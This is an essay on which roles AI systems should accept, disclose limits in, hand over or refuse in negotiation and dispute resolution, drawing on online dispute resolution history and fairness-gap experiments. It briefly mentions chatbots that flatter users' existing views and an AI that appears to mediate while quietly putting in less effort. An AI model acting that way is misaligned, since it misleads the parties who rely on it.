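# Which roles AI should refuse or hand over in negotiation and conflict resolution

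## Roles in a dispute, and what it means for an AI to refuse or defer

Negotiation and conflict resolution are how people with competing interests reach a settlement, from neighbours haggling over a fence to a judge's ruling. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part across most of that range. Some advise one side in private, some make offers on a person's behalf, some mediate, and some draft decisions that judges and arbitrators sign. Humans in these jobs work under conditions, such as professional standards of conduct for mediators, and people disagree about which of the jobs an AI should take at all. A role boundary is a rule that sets which functions an AI may perform in a dispute and when it must stop.

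Where the boundary should lie depends on the role. We can distinguish the roles fairly well by asking whom the role-holder serves and who has the final say.

| Procedure | Whom the role-holder serves | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | One party, if someone bargains for that party | The parties, since either can walk away |
| Facilitation | The whole group | The group |
| Mediation | Both parties, as a neutral | The parties |
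| Arbitration | Both parties, as a neutral | The arbitrator, because the parties agreed to accept the decision |
| Adjudication | The law, as a neutral | The judge, whether or not both parties wanted to come |

Facilitation and mediation look alike in the table, but a facilitator's discussion may not involve a dispute. The facilitator keeps time and draws out quiet members. A mediator works on a particular dispute and tries to help the parties reach their own agreement. Some mediators only guide the talk (facilitative mediation), while others propose or assess solutions (evaluative mediation). If an evaluative mediator says a court would probably split the money in half, the parties don't have to accept that split, but someone without a lawyer may hear it as a ruling. That misunderstanding could undermine what mediators call self-determination, the principle that the parties decide freely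 whether to settle and on what terms.

Arbitrators and judges differ in where their power comes from. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, traces an arbitrator's authority to a contract clause that the parties accepted, whereas a state can compel people to take part in a lawsuit. Some procedures also combine roles. Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, charted the common procedures for eBay and included "med/arb", in which a neutral third party starts as a mediator and becomes the arbitrator if the talks fail.

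### One couple, five roles

Take a separating couple, Ruth and Sam, who own a house and have two children. Ruth wants to stay in the house until the younger child leaves primary school. Sam wants to sell now, because he needs his share to rent somewhere near that school. Both want the children on weekday nights.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot what she should hold out for. As her private adviser the AI serves Ruth alone and decides nothing, since nothing happens until she acts, and Sam may never learn that it exists. But it hears only her account. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, reports a warning from Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the English courts service: chatbots tend to affirm what users already believe, and so could turn people who came in good faith into intransigent litigants. Byrom's argument runs from research on social judgement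 to family disputes, so the effect on actual separations is an inference, if a plausible one. American family lawyers have a more mundane complaint, which Stenlund (2026), in *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor*, relays from the *Wall Street Journal*. Clients arrive with AI-written filings and bad legal arguments, and sorting these out raises the bill. (Lawyers have a stake in saying so, but they can at least count the hours.)

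Now Ruth lets the AI write to Sam and accept a deal if it is good enough. She is the principal and the AI is her delegate. It still serves only her, but it now has part of the final say, because Ruth has to state in advance what she would agree to. This is easy for money, where she might ask for at least 55 percent of what remains after the mortgage. But she may forget to mention that she works late on Wednesdays, or that she would give up a lot of money to have the children at Christmas. If the AI accepts an offer within her stated terms, it commits her despite these omissions. Sam also now has a reason to want to know that he is bargaining with a machine.

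If the couple ask the AI to mediate, it works for both of them and they again have the final say. Each can now tell it things the other does not know. Sam might confide that he would wait two years for the sale if he had the children on Wednesdays and Thursdays, an arrangement that would also solve Ruth's problem with her late shift. AI may be well suited to spotting such exchanges. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an AI mediator suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did.

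Software was doing parts of this job long before chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024) describes Family Winner, a program into which each partner separately enters the items of property and how much each one matters to them. The program proposes a division, and if the couple reject it, they rank whatever is still in contention. Another program, Split-Up, compares 94 factors in a divorce with the outcomes of earlier cases. Both programs are better suited to decisions about the house than to decisions about childcare, where the two children are the most affected but enter no values.

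The talks fail, and Ruth and Sam end up before a judge. An AI reads both their statements and drafts a ruling for the judge, who formally has the final say and signs it. How much the judge really decides depends on how they review the draft. If they read both statements and rewrite half of it, they have decided the case, but if they only skim it, their role is closer to that of a witness. The judiciary in England and Wales issued guidance on this in October 2025. As the law firm Myerson explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Divorce Proceedings*, judges may use AI for preparatory work such as summarising documents, while weighing competing interests stays with people. It is less clear what happens in practice. According to Hilborne, family judges already use a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot, although Microsoft advises against any use that could affect a person's legal status or rights.

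In the final case, the AI's output takes effect without Ruth and Sam signing it. It settles who lives in the house and where the children sleep on Wednesdays, and they cannot turn it down. Had they chosen arbitration, they would at least have agreed beforehand to be bound. If the AI works only from the file, an old objection from family practice also applies. In the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory's *Bridget Lindley Memorial Lecture 2026*, one of Lindley's former students and a former colleague from the Family Rights Group remember her as believing that you could never judge a family's situation from paper. Her point applies to human judges too, but a human judge can call the parents in and watch them answer.

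### Four possible responses

An AI asked to take one of these roles can simply accept. For example, if Ruth wants to know what a lender will ask for before she takes over the mortgage, the AI has little to warn her about.

The AI can also accept the role and disclose its limits, which means telling all the parties that it is an AI and what it cannot do or guarantee. A note in Ruth's settings menu is not enough, because Sam would not see it. The AI should disclose the limits that bear on this dispute. For example, an AI that mediates by text cannot see who else is in the room. Draper, in *The Pull of Unbiased AI Mediators*, lists this among the worries legal-aid workers raised in 2019, because someone might complete a legally binding step online while sitting next to the person who is pressuring them.

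To defer, or hand over, is to pass a decision or the whole role to a named person, with the information that person needs. An AI would be deferring if it sent the file to the mediator on duty, with a note that the couple have agreed on the sale date but can't agree on weekdays, and that Sam stopped replying after a message about money. Telling Ruth that she may wish to consult a professional would not count as deferring. An AI can also defer on one issue and keep another, so it might continue to work on the house while a person takes over the childcare.

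An AI refuses a role when it openly declines it, whether or not a person is available to take over. Deferring requires such a person. If no mediator is on duty, an AI whose only instruction is to hand over has no one to send the file to, and somebody must have decided beforehand whether it then carries on or stops. An AI that appears to mediate while putting in less effort has not refused, and it leaves Ruth and Sam worse off than a refusal would, because they will not look for anyone else.

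### Refusing a role and refusing a task

An AI that will not mediate can still summarise the papers for a human mediator, and most working arrangements today rely on this distinction between mediating and assisting. *AI Mediation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, cites the designers of the mediation software NextLevel, who concluded that chatbots should assist the mediator but not make decisions. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), written for British practitioners, does not list forbidden tools because there are too many tools and they change too fast. Mediators must check outputs by hand, get their clients' consent, and consider whether a tool could make them appear biased.

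A rule can also bar a task regardless of the AI's role. Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law* (2026) warns people in New South Wales, Australia, that they cannot use AI to record or transcribe a mediation. Even a task as minor as note-taking can affect a mediation, where people speak freely partly because they expect no record.

A task can become a role without anyone renaming it. Program on Negotiation recounts a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the tenant's guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000. He kept the number sealed and asked both sides whether they would accept it, unseen, if they stayed deadlocked. They agreed, resumed bargaining, and settled at $270,000. ChatGPT's task was to suggest a number to the mediator, but once the parties had promised to accept that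 number, it would have decided the case if the talks had failed. The account attributes the settlement to the parties' wish to keep ChatGPT out of the decision, but one case cannot show that, and a sealed number from a retired judge might have worked just as well. The boundary of a role therefore depends both on what the AI produces and on what the people around it have agreed to do with the output.

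### Online dispute resolution and the "fourth party"

Software took over some of these roles long before language models. Rainey's *Conflict Engagement and ICT* traces this history to 1992, when the US National Science Foundation allowed commerce on the internet. Strangers began to trade across borders, which led to more disputes than any court could handle. The methods people built to resolve them became known as online dispute resolution (ODR), which covers any use of information and communications technology to help disputants settle.

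In 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, ran a dispute resolution pilot for the auction site eBay. A link on an obscure help page brought his centre a flood of cases. Two years later he and Janet Rifkin published *Online Dispute Resolution*, the first book on the subject. A dispute has two parties and often a neutral third party, and Katsh and Rifkin proposed counting technology as a "fourth party" with its own role.

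eBay took the idea further than anyone. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, describes the system he built there from 2003. Only about 1 percent of purchases went wrong, but that made more than 60 million disputes a year, worth $100 on average. A thousand skilled mediators could not have kept up, and hardly anyone will pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. Rule's answer was a staircase. Software first diagnosed the problem, then helped buyer and seller negotiate, and if that failed eBay or its payment company PayPal decided. Either side could move the case up a step. The software even wrote the buyer's opening message, from a form, because angry first messages set the tone for everything after them.

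Rule's slides from 2010 put the share of disputes resolved entirely by software at 90 percent, and Colorado Lawyer gives a figure above 90 percent for 2014. The slides also record that most cases ended amicably, so in at least four disputes out of ten the buyer and seller must have reached an agreement with only software between them, and kept the final say. The 54 million disputes that software resolved each year were therefore not all decided by it. Algorithms did decide some cases outright, as eBay confirmed in ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), where the examples are yes-or-no questions such as whether the payment arrived or whether there is a tracking number.

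The process for unpaid items had no human neutral. The seller reported the item, the buyer had seven days to respond, and the seller could then close the case with a strike against the buyer. The system automatically suspended buyers who got too many strikes in a short time. Buyers could appeal, but they did not know that the system granted every first appeal. A person read only second appeals, and since 98 percent of appeals were first ones, millions of cases led to a few thousand human reviews a year.

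This worked for reasons that do not apply to Ruth and Sam. Draper distinguishes systems that filter cases into a few possible outcomes (all of the money, some of it, none of it, or court) from systems that help people record any outcome they can all accept. A dispute over an unpaid item suits a filter, and eBay could undo a mistaken strike by granting the appeal. Childcare has no short list of outcomes, and a later correction cannot undo a year that a child has spent under a mistaken arrangement.

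Rule learned that users rarely saw eBay as an impartial mediator, because it also set the fees, promoted some listings over others and suspended accounts. He had first assumed that it could mediate credibly because it was neither buyer nor seller. Rainey (2016) makes the broader point that a platform's developers influence the disputes on it through the assumptions they build into it. An AI mediator might therefore serve the company that supplies it rather than either party.

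### Two senses of legitimacy

A procedure has normative legitimacy if it has a right to be accepted, whatever people think of it. Consent is one possible source of that right, which is why an arbitrator, unlike a passing stranger, can bind two people who signed a contract agreeing to arbitration.

Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people see a procedure as fair and accept its result. Researchers can measure it by asking the people involved or by watching whether they comply.

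Perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. An eBay buyer who won a first appeal may well have felt that someone had given the explanation a fair hearing, when nobody had read it. The two can also be hard to distinguish in what people say. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one participant held that an AI should not count as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. The remark is evidence of how legitimate AI seems to that participant. It is also an argument that an AI ought to have less authority, and the number of participants who agree does not affect whether that argument is sound.

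## Arguments for and against requiring a human

Psychologists have studied for about fifty years why people accept one procedure and resent another. They use "procedural justice" to mean how fair people judge a process to be, as distinct from whether the result is fair or whether they liked it. Their research identifies what people want from a procedure, and most arguments for requiring a human start from one of those wants. However, the research cannot settle whether anyone is owed a human judge or mediator.

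### What people want from a procedure

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, studied control over the process (which evidence and arguments come forward) and control over the outcome. Ruth and Sam keep both in mediation. Before a judge, they still choose what to present, but the judge controls the outcome. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued a fair process because it leads to fair decisions. If so, the partners should have no complaint about an AI that lets them both put their case and then decides it better than a judge would.

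Allan Lind and Tom Tyler found this explanation too narrow because people also treat the way an authority handles them as a sign of where they stand in their community (Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, 2011, *Procedural Justice and the Rule of Law*). People look for a chance to tell their story (voice), neutrality, trustworthy motives, and courtesy and respect. In one of Tyler's studies, treatment that affected people's sense of standing had a statistical weight of 0.5 in predicting whether they saw an authority as legitimate, compared with 0.2 for what they got out of it. If a judge listens patiently to Sam, Sam can infer that a member of his own community takes him seriously, but it is less clear what he can infer from the patience of a chatbot, which would be just as patient with anyone.

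Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler argue that people want the same things outside court. Their main concerns in arbitration are neutrality and trust, because one party often supplies the list of arbitrators. Dean Pruitt and colleagues followed up with parties to mediation after six months and found that people had kept their agreements mainly when the process had seemed fair, whatever they thought of the terms. Even when law students negotiated a simulated contract dispute with no neutral third party present, how fairly the other side had treated them predicted their enthusiasm for the deal better than the deal itself did.

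Mediators create these impressions on purpose. In a 2026 article in the American Arbitration Association's *Fairness*, a mediator describes a dispute over more than $10 million between a hospital and its purchasing organisation. The mediator gave both sides equal time, made eye contact, summarised what they had said and acknowledged their frustration, and reports that the posturing then faded. This is a mediator's account of a success, so it is weak evidence that the techniques work. A language model can use most of these techniques in text, though it can't make eye contact.

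But people can feel heard when nobody has listened, as with eBay's automatic appeals. Survey experiments have begun to test how well AI does on measures of procedural justice, but an AI could do well on all of them and still be wrong to use as the decision-maker. Five arguments for requiring a human concern whether an AI should decide the case even if people feel it treats them fairly.

### A hearing and a mind that can hear

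People are entitled to a hearing before someone settles their dispute. A hearing requires a listener who understands what they say and lets it affect the outcome. An AI does not understand what people say, so it cannot give them a hearing.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) supports the claim about understanding. An AI might accurately predict how a good judge would decide Ruth's case, but it would do so through correlations, for instance between patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that would hardly give Ruth what she means by a hearing.

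The philosopher John Tasioulas is more concerned with the reasons Ruth is given for the decision. His *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) describes four ways they can fail her. An explanation may be unavailable, because the owner keeps it secret or because even the designers do not know it. It may be too technical for her to follow. It may be the wrong sort of explanation, as with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, a method that could give mostly correct answers without justifying any of them. Or the system may produce good legal reasons that played no part in the decision. This last problem is the serious one with current language models, since any of them will write Ruth two readable pages on why she lost, whether or not those reasons affected the decision.

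In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Volokh thinks we should judge a program by its output, not by how it produced it. He would enter the program in a competition against, say, ten average judges. A panel of experts would read all the opinions without knowing who wrote which, and if the program's were at least as persuasive as the average judge's, it would be good enough to replace a judge. To decide a real case, the program would draft an argument for each possible result and pick the most persuasive. But Ruth wants to know whether her own argument could have changed the result, and a panel that reads only the finished opinion cannot tell her.

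Part of this dispute can be tested, though. If Ruth suspects that her late shift on Wednesdays was ignored, someone can delete the mention of it from the file, run the case again and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do that with a human judge, who would remember the first hearing. So an AI could meet the demand that what she says affect the result, and could perhaps prove it better than a court can.

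The remaining demand is that somebody take in what she says. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that this can support a right. He points out that a defendant without legal training may find a human court about as baffling as an algorithm, and he suspects that our children will see the wish to talk to a human as a matter of taste. Tasioulas cites Huq on the opacity of human minds, but answers that people can interpret one another because they share a human nature, so a judge's mind is not opaque in the way an algorithm is.

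If the argument is sound, it applies to mediation at least as much as to judging, because listening to the parties is a large part of what a mediator offers. It hardly applies to bargaining, because Ruth's negotiator does not owe Sam a sympathetic hearing, although Sam will probably be more willing to sign if he gets one.

### Answerability

When a judge orders the sale of the house, Ruth knows whose decision it was. Tasioulas argues that judges can answer for their rulings because they have committed themselves to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to each ruling as what the law requires. An AI cannot reflect and decide whether to commit itself to anything, so it cannot take responsibility for a ruling. If those who exercise power over people must answer to them for it, an AI should not exercise that power.

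Defenders of AI judges can reply that people still answer for the system, because they chose its design, its training data and the cases it handles. Tasioulas grants that this matters but regards it as a different kind of responsibility, because the designers answer to everyone affected for the system in general and may never have anticipated the ruling on Ruth's house. Volokh goes further in a passage that Tasioulas quotes, arguing that the judge's oath and sense of responsibility are means to fair and sound results, and that we could do without them if we got those results more cheaply some other way.

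As evidence against this, Tasioulas says that litigants who lose, and who think the judge got the law wrong, may still value having had a judge who took responsibility for the decision. People probably do value that, but they might do so because answerable judges are usually more careful. If so, Volokh is right about why having such a judge matters.

A human signature does not guarantee answerability either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for contested unemployment benefits. An AI reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee reviews and signs. The plan is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees who disagree have to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Five minutes is barely enough to read a transcript, and disagreeing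 makes more work, so a referee could easily end up answering for a ruling they had not thought through.

This argument is stronger the more power a role has, so it is strongest for judges and arbitrators. An evaluative mediator's forecast of a court ruling also has some influence on what Sam signs, and somebody should answer for a bad forecast. When an AI bargains for Ruth, she can answer for its offers herself if she knew what it might offer.

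### Mercy and moral responsibility

Rules sometimes produce injustices that their authors did not foresee, and some people who have broken a rule deserve leniency. Someone has to recognise these cases and depart from the rule. The argument for a human is that this takes moral judgment, and that only someone who can bear moral responsibility should exercise it. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court whom Tasioulas quotes, described a widespread image of AI as an "infernal machine" that would be deaf to pleas for mercy. (Not everyone wants judges to listen to such pleas. Kant thought that courts should ignore equity, the practice of bending a rule to avoid injustice.)

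Huq objects that mercy is discretionary. Nobody is entitled to it, so nobody can claim a right to a human judge in the hope of receiving it. Tasioulas's discussion suggests a reply. The law often makes room for leniency, as when sentencing guidelines count an offender's repentance, and a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice is doing what reason requires, not acting on a whim. But this reply creates a problem for those who want a human judge, because if there are objective reasons for leniency, an AI might learn to recognise them, perhaps more reliably than a tired judge.

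Huq conceded in 2020 that machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and would be for the foreseeable future. He was writing about tools that predict an outcome from many past cases. Language models can weigh the ethical considerations in almost any dispute described to them, so this technical limit is mostly gone, though that doesn't settle whether we should let them decide such questions.

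Outside court, the decision to show mercy rests mostly with the parties. If Sam falls behind on his share of the mortgage, Ruth can let him off, and a mediator can at most suggest it. The argument from mercy still has some force against delegates who negotiate for a party. An AI instructed to collect every payment might never show Ruth the letter that would have made her relent. But that is a reason for the AI to hand the decision back to Ruth, and a human negotiator with the same instructions would have the same duty.

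### Respect from a fellow human

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor rushes between patients, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the free doctor learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes only with consent. A good trial resembles the free doctor's visit, because the parties give the judge their reasons and the judge gives reasons back, under a law that binds all of them. Tasioulas calls this reciprocity, and thinks it requires someone on each side who can weigh reasons and choose to act on them. In 2019 Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites as fellow sceptics, wrote of "role-reversible" judgment, in which the person judging could one day be the person on trial.

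The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with want a human judge even if the human would make more mistakes than an algorithm, though she would choose the algorithm herself.

Huq argues that the same concern can favor a machine, which might spare people some of what they face in a crowded welfare office or criminal court. There, a powerful stranger may look over their failings in public, rank them in a minute or two and perhaps take a dislike to them. Huq cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But his examples are mostly about disclosure. Ruth might prefer to type her debts into a form and still want a person to decide what follows from them, and a procedure can offer both. Tasioulas admits that real judges often fall short of Plato's free doctor. He says that with a human there is at least the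 possibility of reciprocity, and so room for hope, but this is little comfort to someone who gets a bad judge.

Another common complaint is that algorithms fail to treat people as individuals, because they rely on statistics about others. Huq thinks this matters little when the decision is a prediction, since seat-belt laws rest on statistics too. He is more sympathetic when the question is what somebody did. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because he is looking at it. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed. Penalties based on statistical evidence like the owner's deter nobody, because a person's behaviour doesn't affect whether they are penalised. But an AI that checks Sam's bank statements for hidden money has the friend's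 kind of evidence, so the complaint applies to a kind of evidence rather than to machines.

Respect of this kind matters most when someone passes judgment. It therefore matters somewhat in evaluative mediation, but very little in bargaining or when a mediator only guides the discussion.

### Offices that a community confers

Judges and jurors act in the name of a community that has given them their office. Communities have always given these offices to people, usually their own members, so an AI that decides a lawsuit exercises authority that nobody has given it.

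The law still largely reflects this view. Huq thinks the US constitutional right to a jury, as courts now read it, would probably rule out a finding of guilt by a machine. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community. Stern (2024), a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, surveys courts internationally in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, and finds that most jurisdictions welcome AI for access and administration but hold strongly that for now it should not replace the judge's decision.

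A community can change its mind about whom or what it authorises. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require constitutional amendments, but thinks we could make them. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new democracy in which human legislators write the laws and a state model called Judge.AI applies them. One could object that Judge.AI would be a procedure rather than an officeholder, like a coin toss that settles a tied election, but the citizens would still have authorised the result. The argument therefore gives no permanent reason against AI judges, though it does give a strong reason against installing one without asking the community. This could happen if a court administrator buys drafting software and the judges gradually stop changing the drafts.

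It is also the narrowest of the arguments for a human, because private arbitrators, mediators and delegates hold no public office.

### Choice, access and human error

Ruth and Sam might prefer a machine. If they may appoint a retired judge or Sam's uncle as their arbitrator, it is hard to see what principle stops them from appointing an AI, whatever the US arbitration statute turns out to permit. Their agreement would supply the authority that an AI judge lacks. They can also waive the respect that a human would have shown them, but they cannot waive anything on behalf of their children.

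People also need to understand the choice and be free to make it. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler note that large companies often write arbitration into standard contracts whose signers do not understand what they are giving up, and that people short of money may feel pressure to settle in court-ordered mediation when they would rather see a judge. Informed adults who may choose a machine should also be able to choose a human, and the law does more to protect that second choice. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq would say that this right lacks a good moral foundation. But Shany (2023), who studied how new human rights have won recognition in practice, lists broad political support as one of the grounds, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. A right to a human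 decision might therefore gain recognition even if Huq is correct about its moral foundation.

One argument against requiring a human is that AI could widen access to justice, since few people now get any hearing. Tasioulas cites an OECD finding that only 46 percent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, notes that few people in surveys of legal needs mention mediation or arbitration, so these are not making up for the lack of hearings. Even people who sue seldom reach a trial. Draper reports that of the 98,786 tort cases US federal district courts closed in 2002 and 2003, 1,647 went to trial. Volokh expects AI judges to make the system cheaper and quicker, and so more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants.

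If Ruth and Sam can afford nothing else, an AI that cannot answer for its decisions may well be better than two more years of arguing in the kitchen. But this justifies using an AI only where no other procedure is available. Once a cheap AI procedure exists, governments have less reason to fund human courts, which Tasioulas observes have never attracted many votes. Levesque (2024) calls the likely result "analog privilege", in which the well-off keep their human professionals and everyone else gets a cheap approximation. If providing a human judge is a form of respect, that respect would then go to those who can pay for it.

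Human judges are also inconsistent. When a US system assigned asylum applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Cass Sunstein, whose work Tasioulas discusses, argues that an algorithm would at least give the same answer every time, though he concedes that the answer might be wrong. Language models are less consistent than the algorithms he had in mind, because they usually generate words partly at random and may respond differently when someone rephrases the question. A court would have to test them for consistency.

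Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily help. It did help Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case Huq discusses. She was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq points out that reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and that the people who appeal will often be those with money and confidence rather than those with a good case. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, disparities between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Studies found that probation officers made a risk tool less accurate when they overrode it. Huq would rather correct the system for everyone, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*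 (2024), agrees, and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions where these are better.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions that can later be checked, such as whether someone will reoffend. A decision about where Ruth and Sam's children sleep on Wednesdays can't be checked in the same way. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons of human and machine flaws tend to leave out. Human error is therefore a good reason to use AI for questions that have a right answer, but a weaker one in a dispute about what matters most to a family.

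### If AI were more accurate and more empathetic than people

Suppose that an AI made fewer mistakes than any judge and treated Ruth and Sam with more warmth and patience than any mediator. The argument from mercy would fail first, because such an AI would be better at recognising who deserves leniency. The argument about hearing would depend on whether the AI really understands Ruth and Sam or only writes what an empathetic listener would write. Someone who thinks that a hearing requires understanding could object only in the second case, and there is no agreed way to tell which case applies.

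Even an accurate and warm AI could not take responsibility for its decisions. A person could take responsibility by studying the file and adopting the decision as their own, but this would lose much of the time saved. The argument from respect would also hold, because the AI would still not be a fellow human, and the argument from office would hold until the community decided otherwise. But requiring a human would do more harm with every mistake that the AI could have prevented, and an asylum seeker facing the judge who admits 5 percent would probably not want to accept that harm.

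The arguments from answerability, respect and office mostly concern the power to bind people. They give little reason to stop an AI that is better than a human from mediating, or from bargaining for someone who wants it to. Objections to AI in those roles therefore have to rest on how well it does the work and whether the parties freely chose it. Even for judges, Tasioulas would weigh the losses and gains of each proposal rather than ban AI generally, and the answer may differ between parking fines and childcare.

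## How people judge procedures run by a human, an AI or both

A procedure works badly if Ruth and Sam will not accept its result. If Ruth thinks an AI judge treated her unfairly, she will probably be slower to obey its order about the house, even if the order is right. Researchers have therefore asked thousands of people to rate the same procedure when a human runs it, when an AI runs it, or when a human checks an AI's work.

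### The human-AI fairness gap

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured what they call the human-AI fairness gap, the amount by which people rate the same procedure as less fair when an AI runs it. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans, a sample matched to the population, one of three short stories about a man who gets an unfavorable decision. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the shop's terms send him to arbitration. In the second, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces five to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter after robbing a bank, where a teller died of a heart attack.

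The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower on average. A hearing added 0.297 points, and a decision that people could follow added 0.305. The gap was about as large for the camera as for the prison sentence, although one might expect people to mind an algorithm less when it only has to look for a smudge. The story itself mattered more than who decided it. With a human in charge, participants rated the sentencing almost 1.4 points fairer than the camera arbitration, a difference about three times the size of the gap. (Perhaps they simply thought John was right about the lens.)

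In March 2021 the team repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.578 points. Their regression implies these average ratings:

| Who decides on bail | Without a hearing | With a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the gap by having the AI hold hearings and make decisions people can follow. But in the table, a hearing raises a human judge's score at least as much as an algorithm's, so the gap remains if both hold one. On these figures, an algorithm that offers both a hearing and a decision people can follow scores about the same as a judge who offers neither. That comparison is realistic for someone whose claim an official would otherwise decide from the file. If a human judge would also hear Ruth, she would probably still prefer the human.

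The experiment also set a strict standard for a decision that people can follow. Participants read that the decision-maker had used a flowchart that let anyone see how much each factor counted and what would have happened if one had been different. A language model's two pages of reasons do not meet that standard, since the reasons may have played no part in the decision. The extra 0.3 points may therefore not be justified for today's systems, but people might still give them because it is hard to tell whether a fluent explanation is true.

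The researchers also asked participants how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had his say. They then estimated how much of the gap in the bail story each belief explained. Doubts about accuracy explained 29.3 percent and doubts about thoroughness 27.3 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker had understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and beliefs about whether he would feel he had had his say explained only 2 percent.

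People care about having their say, since a hearing raised the ratings of both judges and algorithms. The figure for voice doesn't contradict this, because they didn't think John got much less of a say from an algorithm than from a judge. The argument that a hearing requires a mind that can hear gets only modest support. The questionnaire's closest measure of this, understanding, explains about an eighth of the gap.

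These percentages assume that, after accounting for people's trust in legal authorities, nothing else influences both their beliefs and their fairness ratings. The researchers call this assumption strong and impossible to verify. For example, someone who generally dislikes algorithms might rate them lower on every question. The four beliefs also leave roughly 30 percent of the gap unexplained. None of the questions covered who would be accountable for the decision, so accountability could explain some of the remainder, as could unfamiliarity.

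The gap has not gone away since the studies of 2020 and 2021, whose participants had never used ChatGPT. If doubts about accuracy cause much of it, it should shrink as AI improves and people notice. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 people rated a legal decision after being told different things about who had made it. Those who thought an AI judge had made it rated it significantly lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats people.

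### When a human has the final say

Few courts plan to let an AI decide alone. They are more likely to adopt a hybrid procedure, in which an AI recommends or drafts and a person makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how people judge such procedures, with 7,651 participants across two experiments. Each participant judged a sentencing, bail or arbitration decision made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People again thought the algorithm less fair than the human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation and made the final decision, even when the human hardly scrutinised anything.

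*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Langenbach, 2025) presented an earlier stage of this work, with more than 4,800 observations. The researchers told some participants that the judge had reviewed the case thoroughly and others that the review had been brief. They varied this for judges with and without an algorithm's help, to separate the effect of a hasty judge from the effect of the algorithm. A brief review was enough to close the fairness gap completely.

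Demir and colleagues also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. But their experiment divided only 264 participants among three kinds of judge, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

An older experiment found that people notice how much of the work the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people about three uses of prediction by public authorities: deciding where to send police patrols, admitting students to schools, and matching refugees with towns. Participants gave the highest fairness ratings to officials who considered the machine's prediction along with other information and then decided for themselves, and the lowest to the machine on its own. Officials who mostly followed the machine were rated in between, and just as fair as officials who worked without one.

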